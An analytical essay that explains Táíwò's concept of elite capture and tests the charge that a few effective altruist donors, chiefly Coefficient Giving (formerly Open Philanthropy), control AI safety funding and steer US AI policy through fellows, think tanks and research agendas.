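# Elite capture: Táíwò's concept and the charge against effective altruist money in AI safety

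## What Táíwò means by elite capture

Elite capture is a term from development economics for well-placed people gaining control of benefits meant for a wider group. The Georgetown philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò has extended it to politics in general, most fully in his book *Elite Capture* (2022). Critics have made a similar charge against effective altruism (EA), a movement that Oxford philosophers began around 2009 and whose members use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Their main target is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is the movement's largest funder of AI safety, meaning research and policy work aimed at preventing severe or catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Critics say that a few rich donors control the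 money and that it steers AI policy to serve narrower interests than the public's. They also say this hurts AI ethics, the research and policy work on harms of AI already in use, such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse. Táíwò and Joshua Stein wrote in 2022 of "capture by the rich". Most other critics make a similar argument without using the term "elite capture" or without citing Táíwò.

### From village aid to politics in general

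The economists asked who benefits when a national government hands a welfare programme to local officials. Local officials know who is poor, but they also answer to the local rich. In *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000), Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee traced the worry to the *Federalist Papers* of 1787 and the view that vested interests can capture lower levels of government more easily. They then built a model of elections to test this view.

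In the model, two parties that want only to win compete for the votes of the poor, the middle class and the rich. Informed voters choose by what each party's policy would do for them. Uninformed voters follow campaign spending, and only the rich have a lobby that pays for campaigns. Each party therefore gives each class a weight in proportion to its informed voters, then gives the rich some extra. This extra weight is the share of the rich who pay into the lobby, multiplied by the power of campaign money to win votes and by the party's chance of winning. Campaign money is more powerful where more voters are uninformed. If every voter were informed, it would win no votes, the rich would get no extra weight, and each party would aim for the highest average welfare.

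In Bardhan and Mookherjee's analysis, tightly organised local elites and poorly informed local voters count against local government, while other factors, such as less predictable local elections, can count in its favour. They left the net effect to empirical research. More than two decades later, Mookherjee (2023), in *Decentralised targeting of transfer programmes*, reported that evaluations had found corruption, elite capture and clientelism (the trading of favours for political support) undermining such programmes, and suggested that governments consider closer monitoring and some recentralisation.

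That remedy moves power upward, and some scholars distrust the term for this reason. Peter Shapland, Annemarie van Paassen and Conny Almekinders argue in *How the elite capture critique is used to legitimise top-down control* that development professionals invoke capture by local elites to justify keeping project money in their own hands. In *The Sea That We Swim In*, a review of Táíwò's book for the Sydney Review of Books, Carol Que adds that the aid world's usage ignores capture by foreign charities and donors. The charge against Open Philanthropy reverses that usage by accusing the donor of capture.

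### Three formulations

Táíwò took up the term in two essays in 2020. The first, *Identity Politics and Elite Capture*, appeared in the Boston Review in May and discussed what had become of identity politics. The Combahee River Collective, a group of Black lesbian socialists in Boston, popularised that phrase in 1977 as a way of building coalitions, but Táíwò thought better-off people had since used it for their own ends. He insisted that the same thing also happens in universities, socialist organisations and gay politics, and the book extends the claim to almost everything in social life.

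Táíwò worded the idea in three ways, with different meanings. The first, the control formulation, is in his other 2020 essay, *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, written for the magazine The Philosopher. It describes elite capture as "the control over political agendas and resources by a group's most advantaged people". The other two are in the book, and Benjamin Mitchell-Yellin quotes both in *Power to the People*, his review for The Raven. On page 10, Táíwò writes of political projects "hijacked in principle or in effect by the well positioned and resourced". On page 22, he describes how an advantaged few can take a resource or institution that might have benefited most people and steer it toward their own "narrower interests and aims".

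The control formulation doesn't specify what the advantaged do with their control, so a committee of aristocrats who ran a village entirely for the villagers' good would count. The hijacking formulation is more demanding, because it requires a project that had members and a purpose of its own before the elite took it over. The steering formulation requires only a resource or institution that *could* serve the many, whether or not it ever has.

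The difference matters for philanthropy. To show that rich donors hijacked effective altruism, a critic has to show that the movement was headed somewhere else before their money arrived. A critic who says that they steer resources doesn't need that history, since any large fortune could have served the many. The steering formulation is therefore the natural one to apply to a grantmaker, but it makes the charge depend mostly on the word "narrower".

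Táíwò follows the political scientist Jo Freeman in treating "elite" as a relation between a smaller group and a larger one in a particular setting, so the same person can be elite in one setting and rank low in another. The columnist Ben Burgis complains, in Damage's *"Uncaptured" Identity Politics is No Substitute for a Politics of Class*, that the word is so broad it covers white people as a whole and anyone with a large Twitter following. He has a point, though it applies mainly to loose uses of the word. A critic who calls someone an elite in this sense should be ready to say which larger group the person is elite in relation to and what the person has power over.

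### How capture works without a plot

The essay in The Philosopher opens with a phone call between Táíwò and Helen, a freelance journalist. She had dropped a story because she had no idea what it was like to be Black, and she offered him her notes so he could write it. Táíwò is Black, but he was also a tenure-track professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood Helen had in mind.

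Táíwò was on the other end of the line because of a selection process. The US immigration law of 1965 favoured skilled workers, which helped his parents enter the country. Their advantages, and those of the Nigerian community around them, helped him get into advanced classes at school and then into higher education. The same advantages that got him the offer also separated him from the people in Helen's story. Táíwò thinks that people in rooms of power, whether a newsroom or the White House Situation Room, have generally passed through filters that kept out the people they are then supposed to speak for.

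Once people are in the room, they raise the problems they know. Táíwò gave himself as an example in an interview with Matene Toure for Public Seminar. As a graduate student he wanted to fight racism, and he talked about the racism he met every day, which was in his course syllabuses. Prisons, immigration law and the International Monetary Fund came lower on his list. He was sincere, and the syllabuses deserved criticism, but he was steering the conversation in a very privileged room toward the troubles of people like himself.

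In the book, Táíwò retells Hans Christian Andersen's story of the emperor with no clothes and denies that the emperor has fooled the crowd. A merchant may see that the emperor is naked and cheer anyway, because he could suffer badly for staying silent. On this reading, elites don't need to change anyone's mind so long as they can shape what gets rewarded and punished. A researcher who doubts a funder's priorities has a similar reason to write a proposal that fits them.

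Elite capture does not require bad faith. In *Is It Worth It?* (2022), an exchange with a hostile reviewer, Táíwò quotes his book's statement that elite capture is "a kind of system behavior" rather than a conspiracy. In The Nation's interview *When Did the Ruling Class Get Woke?*, he said that it intensifies when the gap between elites and everyone else widens, or when institutions that could restrain elites weaken. Proof that a donor is sincere, vain or greedy therefore does not settle whether the charge is true.

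Helen's offer was a small case of what Táíwò calls deference politics: handing authority to whoever in the room seems to represent a marginalised group. He grants that its motives are usually decent and that it often improves on what came before. His objection is that it leaves the room as it was, with the same people outside. The alternative, constructive politics, means building institutions that redistribute power and that answer to people who are not in the room. (His reply to Helen was to suggest that they write something together.)

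His main example in the essay is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. In April 2014 the city began to draw its water from the Flint River, and within a month residents were reporting discoloured, foul-smelling tap water. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty scientists on its staff, declared the water safe, and later issued a report that kept lead readings within the legal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples. The emergency manager who oversaw the switch was African American, like many of the residents affected, but this did not help them. An alliance with outside scientists who had laboratories did. Residents handed out sampling kits to their neighbours, and the results discredited the agency's report. Years of further campaigning brought new pipes and pushed the state toward a settlement of $600 million. Táíwò does not call this a full victory, since lawyers' fees would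 reduce the payments and no settlement could reverse the poisoning. But the residents had gained the means to find things out for themselves, which respectful listening inside the agency would not have given them.

### What a charge of capture has to prove

The steering formulation contains three claims, and anyone who accuses a funder of elite capture needs evidence for each. The first, control, is that a few people have the deciding say over a resource or institution. The second, steering, is that their say changes what happens, so a donor who pays for something that a ministry was about to do anyway has not steered it. The third, narrower interests, is that the change serves interests or aims of the few that are narrower than those the resource could have served.

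This last premise is hard to apply, because Táíwò writes of "interests and aims", and an aim need not be selfish. A donor who gains nothing can still use a resource that might have served many people to pursue a private enthusiasm. But suppose only a few people hold an aim, and everybody would benefit if they turned out to be right. Whether that aim is narrow depends on whether we count its supporters or its beneficiaries, and the definition does not specify which.

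Suppose that a billionaire buys malaria bed nets for a poor region where people want them. The billionaire controls the money and decides where it goes, which meets the conditions of control and steering. But the nets serve the recipients as they themselves would wish, so the condition of narrower interests is not met. One can still object that nobody chose the billionaire and that nobody in the region could have stopped the money from going elsewhere. That complaint is about unaccountable power, and it may be serious even if there is no capture.

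Suppose a firm pays lobbyists to win a rule that shuts out its rivals. All three premises hold here, and this is also a case of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to serve itself rather than the public. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) say regulatory capture occurs when a policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry actors brought it about by influencing policymakers. They list 15 mechanisms of influence and interviewed 17 AI policy experts about them. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, direct advocacy in 13, industry's influence over academics in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in 9.

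Foundations, like firms, can use several of those mechanisms, including funding academics and setting agendas. But a foundation that doesn't act for an industry falls outside the definition, however much it influences a regulator. Elite capture, by contrast, covers any advantaged few and any resource, public or private. The two charges therefore need different evidence, but critics of AI safety funding sometimes conflate them, notably in the dispute over whether governments should license AI developers.

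If the official who decides on the rule in the lobbying case owns shares in the firm, she has a conflict of interest even if she votes against it. The conflict puts her judgement at risk, but it does not mean that capture has happened. Ordinary influence is also distinct from capture. If the firm's engineers show the regulator that a proposed safety test does not work, and the regulator adopts a better one, the industry has changed policy and the public has gained. Wei and colleagues consider some participation of this sort unavoidable and even desirable, because regulators need the expertise. They also doubt the sincerity of some companies' accusations of regulatory capture, which seem to serve the accusers' own interests. Shapland and his co-authors noticed much the same about the aid professionals.

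### Objections to the concept

Mitchell-Yellin accepts that elite capture is real but thinks Táíwò leaves too little room for individuals. He argues in The Raven that phrases such as "the rooms history has built for us" hide who built the rooms and why. Even the merchant who cheers the emperor does so because he believes cheering is safer. John-Baptiste Oduor, the reviewer in the *Is It Worth It?* exchange, had accused the book of the opposite fault, blaming bad choices by individuals. Táíwò answered that people under pressure from their bosses can still vote for a union or join the protest outside. The Point's essay on the book, *elite capture*, defends him along the same lines, arguing that individuals can chip away at structures even though structures explain most of what happens. This reply explains how people can resist structures but does less to answer Mitchell-Yellin's point about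 those who build them, which matters when the accused are two named donors and their staff. A theory of systems can explain why rich people tend to have sway over charities, but establishing what these particular people decided requires the record of their grants.

Que raises a different worry. If almost everything is prone to elite capture, then capture looks inevitable, and the book gives few details on how to prevent it. Oduor suggests that most people might see even Táíwò's own remedies as elite capture, because a worldwide programme of climate justice would need a class of planners and officials. The best answer, given in The Nation, is that capture comes in degrees. It grows with inequality and shrinks where unions, independent media or other institutions can hold elites back, so taxing top earners or building up such institutions should reduce it. But if every institution is captured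 to some extent, calling one of them captured tells us very little, so a critic of Open Philanthropy needs to show what it is more captured than, and by how much.

Oduor's original review in Jacobin, *Did Elites Really Take Over Identity Politics?*, raised the possibility that identity politics had always belonged to elites, so they had nothing to take over. Burgis also doubts that it began with the Combahee River Collective and gives more of the credit to Booker T. Washington, the Black educator born under slavery. In *Elite Capture: the Right Book at the Right Time*, Bellum (2022) replies, fairly in the case of mass movements, that this view treats the millions who joined the 2020 protests as dupes, as if social movements did not exist independently of the politicians who use them.

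It is much weaker for a private foundation, whose money belonged to the rich before they gave it away. A critic can still use the steering formulation, which does not depend on who first owned the resource, and argue that a fortune of that size could have served the many. Or the critic can name something that never belonged to the donors, such as a government's AI policy, and show that their money influenced it.

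## Whether a few donors control effective altruism

Táíwò made the charge himself in a November 2022 Guardian article with Joshua Stein, a postdoctoral fellow at Georgetown. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had just collapsed after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, secretly used customers' money to cover his own trades. Bankman-Fried, who has since been convicted, had been the richest person in effective altruism, with a fortune of $16 billion. William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, had pitched him the idea of "earning to give", which means making as much money as possible to donate it.

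### The argument in the Guardian

In *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, Táíwò and Stein argue that rich donors have power over charities that serve the poor because they can stop giving when they dislike what a charity is doing, and few rules prevent this. Effective altruism was meant to restrain donors by having them follow the evidence rather than spend on whatever they like. Táíwò and Stein grant that the method improved charity, citing cash transfers to poor people and pandemic preparedness. But they think it failed to restrain donors and instead gave them new tools, such as longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority. They think longtermism lets a technology billionaire fund a pet project and present it as rigorous concern for humanity. They conclude that the movement's culture "practically invites the most egregious forms of capture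 by the rich".

The opening premise is true of almost any foundation, so it doesn't show a problem specific to effective altruism. The argument depends on whether the method restrains donors. If it does, it should sometimes make them fund things they would rather not.

Open Philanthropy wrote in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that its staff sometimes found outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, chose not to pursue, including some conservative groups working on AI policy. The staff could typically offer other donors AI safety grants that they believed were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. Part of that gap has an innocent explanation, because a right-leaning group gains more from right-leaning donors, and many grantees want several sources of income. Still, the staff's calculations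 guided their recommendations but did not bind Moskovitz and Tuna, whose preferences prevailed when the two conflicted.

The complaint about longtermism is weaker. Táíwò and Stein leave its intellectual merits aside and object that it is convenient for the rich, but longtermism could be convenient for them and still be true.

### Redoing the 2021 comparison

Their main evidence is that in 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $80 million for work on risks from advanced AI and $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. Malaria killed 627,000 people in 2020.

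The comparison is between a whole field and one charity. Open Philanthropy gave most of its global health money on the recommendation of GiveWell, the charity evaluator it grew out of. In *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, Karnofsky and Berger put its 2021 support for GiveWell's recommendations at $300 million, out of a little over $400 million in all. By this measure, global health received nearly four times as much as AI. The $300 million included $27 million to another charity, Malaria Consortium, for bed nets in two Nigerian states. Devex's *3 ways evidence-minded donors can prioritize their giving* reported that GiveWell carried $110 million of the total over into 2022 because it had too few projects that were cost-effective enough. The remaining $190 million is still more than twice the AI figure.

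The balance later shifted toward AI. Open Philanthropy had told Devex to expect about $500 million a year for GiveWell, but its first commitment for 2026 was $175 million. By May 2026 its staff expected to spend about $1 billion on AI. A fair comparison made that spring would have supported Táíwò and Stein's argument better than the one they used in 2022.

In July the funder, by then called Coefficient Giving, announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it was raising the $175 million to $1 billion. At the end of November, Reid's *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (2026) announced funding that brought the three-year total to $4.5 billion, including $2 billion for malaria. These are commitments, and only about $373 million had been granted so far in 2026. The Against Malaria Foundation,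 the charity in the original comparison, has also gained. Its *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports that in August it received its largest grant ever from Coefficient, along with a promise of shares from Coefficient's AI and biosecurity investments.

So it is hard to argue that AI has deprived global health of these donors' money. But Reid also explains that the budget grew so fast primarily because Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to spend sooner. Coefficient's staff agreed and gave reasons, and the decision will probably save many children's lives, but it was still up to two people, who could have decided differently.

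### How concentrated the money is

Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, gives rough estimates for eleven funders, some of which pass money to one another. Its figures imply that Coefficient supplied a little over 70% of their combined giving in 2025. They imply a share of about 56% for 2026, because it projects $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation. The OpenAI Foundation is independent of Moskovitz but owns a large stake in an AI company.

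Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of the movement, has traced the same money. Fortune (2025) reported her earlier finding that a small group of donors, including Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of Ethereum and Bankman-Fried, had put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI. Her October 2026 map shows a total of $2.879 billion, about 71% of it from Coefficient. That total includes projected grants as well as past ones, so not all of it has been spent. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited her research in 2025 to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. The organisations' funding does not show this, since people can distrust AI without having heard of any of them.

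Few people make the grant decisions. According to the bulletin, about 110 people work full-time on AI safety grants across all eleven funders, 70 of them at Coefficient. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from one person besides the investigator, and one initial grant of $10 million took 12 days from the first conversation. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post from May 2026, said applicants would probably move more than $30 million in their first year. The post's defenders named several people hired early in their careers who had done well, and a commenter replied that all of them had gone to Harvard or Oxford. If the commenter is right, these hires passed through the kind of filter Táíwò described in his own career.

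Jack Lewars, who advises major donors, compares the result to a market with a single buyer. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), he writes that one programme officer's decision can practically determine whether a grantee survives, and that he has sat in strategy meetings where charities asked what Coefficient would think of an idea. He admits that he runs a fund that might gain from his advice. But the charities he describes resemble Táíwò's merchant, who cheers the naked emperor, and they could act this way even if no one at Coefficient had threatened them.

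Lewars also reports a serious argument for concentrating funding. If many funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs backing from only the most optimistic of them. He answers that this supports having a handful of large funders who consult one another, since a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. The degree of control also varies by cause. By his figures, the Gates Foundation gives about eight and a half times as much each year as Coefficient, so Moskovitz and Tuna do not control global health. They come much closer to controlling AI safety.

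### Power that nobody has abused

Gwilym David Blunt, a political theorist at the University of Sydney, thinks the donors' power is a problem even if they use it well. In *Effective Altruism, Longtermism, and the Problem of Arbitrary Power*, he imagines a billionaire who offers you a far better life than you could otherwise have if you become his slave. The billionaire is known to be decent and promises to use his power only for your benefit. Blunt would refuse, and expects most people to do the same. A person whose rights depend on someone else's goodwill has only privileges, which the other can withdraw. Blunt belongs to the republican tradition in philosophy, which defines domination as uncontrolled power over others, whether or not anyone exercises it. He applies this argument to the Gates Foundation, whose work he admires, and then to effective altruism, which he thinks has never had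 a theory of power beyond using it efficiently and not doing harm.

A grant is not slavery, and a charity may refuse one. How far the argument holds therefore depends on how hard it is to refuse. Refusing is very hard for a grantee with no other possible funder, so Blunt's description fits the people in Lewars's strategy meetings rather well. It fits the general public only if the money also shapes rules they have to live under.

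The Effective Altruism Forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* applies a similar distinction to the July gift. According to the post, the money is likely to do enormous good but, if anything, makes the concentration of power worse.

The donors' defenders reply that people may generally choose which causes to support, and that requiring them to win a vote first would defeat much of philanthropy's purpose. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, made this case to Ben Smith in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). He said that philanthropy suits "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument but neither a majority of voters nor a market. Farm animals and poor people abroad, for example, cannot vote in American elections. Coefficient also publishes much of its reasoning, including its mistakes. It has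 said that it was slow to expand technical safety work and was glad that a smaller independent fund was already making such grants.

Publishing grants lets outsiders criticise a decision but gives them no way to change it. The published record is also incomplete, since the bulletin could not establish how much Coefficient gave in AI safety grants that it does not list. Berger says philanthropy can do without the approval of the majority of voters, but this argument is weaker for AI than for chickens, because those voters are among the people AI safety grants are meant to protect from catastrophe. He makes a better argument in the same interview, that governments move too slowly and somebody must build expertise before they are ready to regulate. That justifies donors in acting early, but it does not justify their keeping control once others can share it.

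### What was there to capture?

Moskovitz and Tuna were involved in effective altruism very early, starting Good Ventures in 2011, the year the movement took its name. If the donors hijacked an existing project, the obvious candidate is the campaign against global poverty, since Blunt, like many others, describes effective altruism as a movement about distant suffering that took up longtermism later. But the GiveWell figures show that they still fund work on global poverty. They have added a second priority that some of the movement's early admirers dislike.

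AI safety is even less likely to have been captured from the public, because the public never controlled it. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field to two small research groups, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, founded in 2000, and Nick Bostrom's at Oxford, founded in 2005. It began with modest gifts from a few private donors. They call it an elite-led project and contrast it with mass movements such as the one for animal welfare. Open Philanthropy began funding the field in 2015 and, in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), takes credit for having "jumpstarted" it. Researchers had been writing about longtermist worries about AI for years before Moskovitz funded any of the work, which counts against the suggestion that these worries were the donors' own preoccupations.

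Animal advocacy is a better case for the critics because it had its own organisations and aims before effective altruist money came. Alice Crary, in *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, argues without using Táíwò's term that the movement's charity raters became "king-makers", which enriched the groups they judged effective and pushed others to change their missions to qualify. At least eight of the nine groups that one rater recommended in 2019 worked on farmed animals, and six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The rater publicly justified its focus on the grounds that 3,400 farm animals are killed for every dog or cat put down in a shelter. That may well be the right priority, but outsiders with money would still have changed the direction of somebody else's movement, which is what a charge of hijacking requires.

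### Who would sit on the panel

Táíwò and Stein point to participatory funding, in which the people affected by grants share control over them, and say that the movement has largely ignored such ideas. Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher and internal critic of the movement, had proposed related reforms. As Blunt summarises them, she wanted more democracy inside effective altruist organisations, protection for whistle-blowers, and internal checks and balances. The organisations had not adopted these reforms when Blunt wrote.

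MacAskill and the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement, responded to the FTX scandal mainly by condemning Bankman-Fried. MacAskill pointed out that his book had insisted on a duty not to do harm. Blunt objects that they treated a fault in the movement's structure as a fault in one man's character. Coefficient has since reduced the number of approvals a grant needs, because it thinks transformative AI may be only a few years away. If its forecast is right, speed could matter a great deal. Blunt's warning applies here too, since rulers have often pleaded an emergency to escape constraints.

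Cremer's reforms would help staff who see something wrong, which is reason enough to support them, but they would not make funding participatory. A vote among effective altruists would spread power from a few dozen people to some thousands, many of them from the same universities, and would give no say to a family in Kogi state that sleeps under a donated mosquito net. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, already recruits temporary grantmakers from the AI safety community, and this also involves more people in funding decisions without including anyone from outside the community.

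Funders of bed nets can find the people affected and ask them, but nobody can assemble everyone whom an AI catastrophe might kill. If longtermists are right, those people include some not yet born. A foundation could appoint a panel of, say, twenty members from different countries and professions, but it would tend to choose people who write good applications in English and can spare the time. They would then speak for billions who had never heard of them. If the foundation kept the money and the final decision, this would be close to the deference politics that Táíwò criticises, because it would add new people without changing how decisions are made. Drawing the members by lot would stop the foundation from choosing them, but they would still depend on its staff for information and on its goodwill to have any effect.

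Constructive politics would require giving the people affected the means to act, as when Flint's residents gained the support of laboratories. Coefficient's new malaria funding goes partway, because GiveWell will make the grants, partly through a partnership with the Global Fund, which works with national malaria programmes. But Coefficient hands so much of its global health grantmaking to GiveWell that, as Lewars notes, GiveWell could be considered an extension of it, and the families who sleep under the nets still have no vote. For AI, the equivalent might be long-term funding that lets unions, consumer groups or legislatures hire their own technical experts, on terms that stop the donor from withdrawing the money if it dislikes their conclusions.

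## Whether the money steers AI policy

Few legislators have their own technical experts, and Open Philanthropy has paid for people to fill that role in Washington. Critics claim that the money buys access to policymakers, that this access changes what policymakers discuss, and that other problems lose attention as a result. Each claim could be true without the next. The evidence is good for the first, weaker for the second, and weakest for the third.

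### Fellows and think tanks

Most of what is known about access comes from Brendan Bordelon's October 2023 Politico article, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young leading on AI legislation. Each of the three had a fellow from the Horizon Institute for Public Service working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just unveiled a plan to license AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows had gone to the Pentagon, the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and two congressional committees that matter for AI rules.

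Horizon, not the senators, paid these fellows, under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows in government offices. Open Philanthropy had started the fellowship and funded its first cohort. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* (2022) records the grant as $2,869,940. Fortune (2023) described the funder as "covertly wielding influence", which goes too far, since Good Ventures lists the grant and Horizon's website carried the fellows' biographies. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a more careful complaint. He told Politico that paying the fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask where they came from, and he wanted full disclosure.

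Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that it does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said it had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. But Bordelon found a document, last updated in August 2022, in which the funder said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, it welcomed ideological diversity and said applicants need not hold any particular worldview. The document does not prove that anyone tested applicants' beliefs, but in it the funder did tell them what it cared about. A fellowship in AI and biosecurity will in any case attract many people who already worry about catastrophe.

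What the fellows did is less clear. Open Philanthropy's website said they would help draft legislation, and at least two attended a closed Senate forum on AI that September. But Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and a Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked largely on a semiconductor law. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot mentioned fellows who worked on auditing AI tools for equity and one who helped run a federal programme of free Covid tests. He also said Horizon turns away donors who want particular policy outcomes.

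Much larger sums went to think tanks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Together, the two grants made up almost all its funding. The RAND Corporation received $5.5 million for work on AI risk in April 2023 and $10 million for biosecurity in May, both to spend as its chief executive, Jason Matheny, saw fit. Matheny had been CSET's founding director and is prominent in effective altruism. In April 2023, a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, also emailed colleagues in the policy world a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties.

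CSET told Politico that it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. RAND said that strict rules stop any funder from influencing its results, and that the grants had no bearing on its advice. Both statements may well be true, and nothing in Politico's report shows that a funder altered a finding. But a funder does not need to alter findings if it chooses an institution whose leader already shares its concerns. It influences policy by deciding which researchers can afford to spend years on a question and then testify about it.

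Horizon's best defence is that Congress is short of technical staff. Zwetsloot said that government offices should ideally have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. Three years later the shortage persists. In October 2026 Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, reported that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ a personal staffer who worked only on AI. Other programmes also help fill the gap. TechCongress announced in *Where They're Serving* that it had placed 15 technologists in congressional offices and committees for 2026.

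This defence answers the complaint that Horizon created the demand for its fellows, but it also implies that the fellows have more influence than its defenders may intend to concede. If an office would otherwise have nobody who understands the subject, the money pays for work that would not have been done without it, and the fellow probably matters more than one adviser among ten would.

The programmes have grown since Politico's report. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate*, a job advert from early 2026, reported more than 80 placements since 2022 and plans for 35 more that year. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) carries the call for the 2027 cohort, which adds a senior grade with a salary of at least $190,000. According to the call, fellows choose which hosts to approach, hosts direct their work, and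 over 90% of alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

Horizon now depends less on a single funder. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings, lists $30.1 million from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, including $11.8 million (about 39%) from Good Ventures. Another $14 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage accounts for other donors, so the totals don't show whose money it was, and Skaggs's request for disclosure still has some merit.

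RAND has received at least $18.5 million more. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* records $2.5 million for policy training and a research fund, and its *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records a later gift of $6 million. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* lists $10 million over three years, from September 2025, for testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities. In the same month CSET made Helen Toner, who had been there since its founding, interim executive director (*Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, 2025). The centre works on several issues, and its research in 2025 ranged from AI agents to the links between China's civilian and military technology.

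### From access to the agenda

In 2022, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute after leaving Google in a dispute over a paper on language models, made a related argument about research. In her Wired essay, *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"*, she says that billionaires' money has built a network of institutes, student groups, career advice and prizes devoted to saving humanity from a hypothetical superhuman AI. She argues that the same circle also finances the race to build such a system, and that researchers neglect smaller tools that would meet people's actual needs. She does not use Táíwò's term "elite capture", but she objects that a privileged few decide what the field works on.

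In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how that network holds together. They analysed its web forums and career advising, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions, and concluded that these four practices reinforce one another and sustain a single community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. A student might join a reading group, follow the forums, then take a job at an AI company, and meet the same assumptions in each place.

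The study describes this community in detail and deliberately leaves others out, so it cannot show whether AI ethics researchers, who have their own conferences and funders, form their views differently. It also does not measure how much of politicians' attention to existential risk in 2023 was due to the network. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, also alarmed many people who had never read the community's forum posts.

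Money and research do not always move together, either. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, drew about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict. This may be because AI companies do much of this work at their own expense. In governance, by contrast, money arrived before publications. That fits the critics' view better, because it suggests that funders were building up a policy field when little of one existed.

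The funder is open about wanting to influence policy. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen say it concentrates on the highest-stakes risks, such as AI that helps someone design a bioweapon or that escapes human control. It funds tests of what AI systems can do, technical and policy safeguards, and training for jobs in government, companies and nonprofits. They name two measures they find valuable, California's SB 53 and a bipartisan Senate bill, both of which would require large developers to adopt certain safety practices. They often find proposed rules on smaller-scale harms too restrictive, and they are typically sceptical of regulation that would do little about the worst cases.

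Berger and Oehlsen add that they support experts who disagree with them. They funded the groups behind two papers that pointed in opposite directions on whether language models make biological attacks easier, and they gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged their own thinking. This is real evidence against the charge that they buy conclusions, and it is more than many foundations do. But both biology papers address the same question about AI's dangers, and a funder can set the agenda by choosing the question, even if it pays for opposing answers.

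It is harder to establish whether legislators took up that agenda because of the money. Politico reported one suggestive case. After Alstott and others testified to a Senate panel about existential risks from AI, Senator Mitt Romney said that they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", which implies that he was already frightened. The Washington Examiner found two fellows who had worked on export controls for advanced chips, which many effective altruists support. It also noted that Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow before he introduced a bill giving American buyers priority for such chips. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had helped with it. Many national security hawks want the same controls because of China, so Banks might have proposed the bill even if he had never hosted a fellow.

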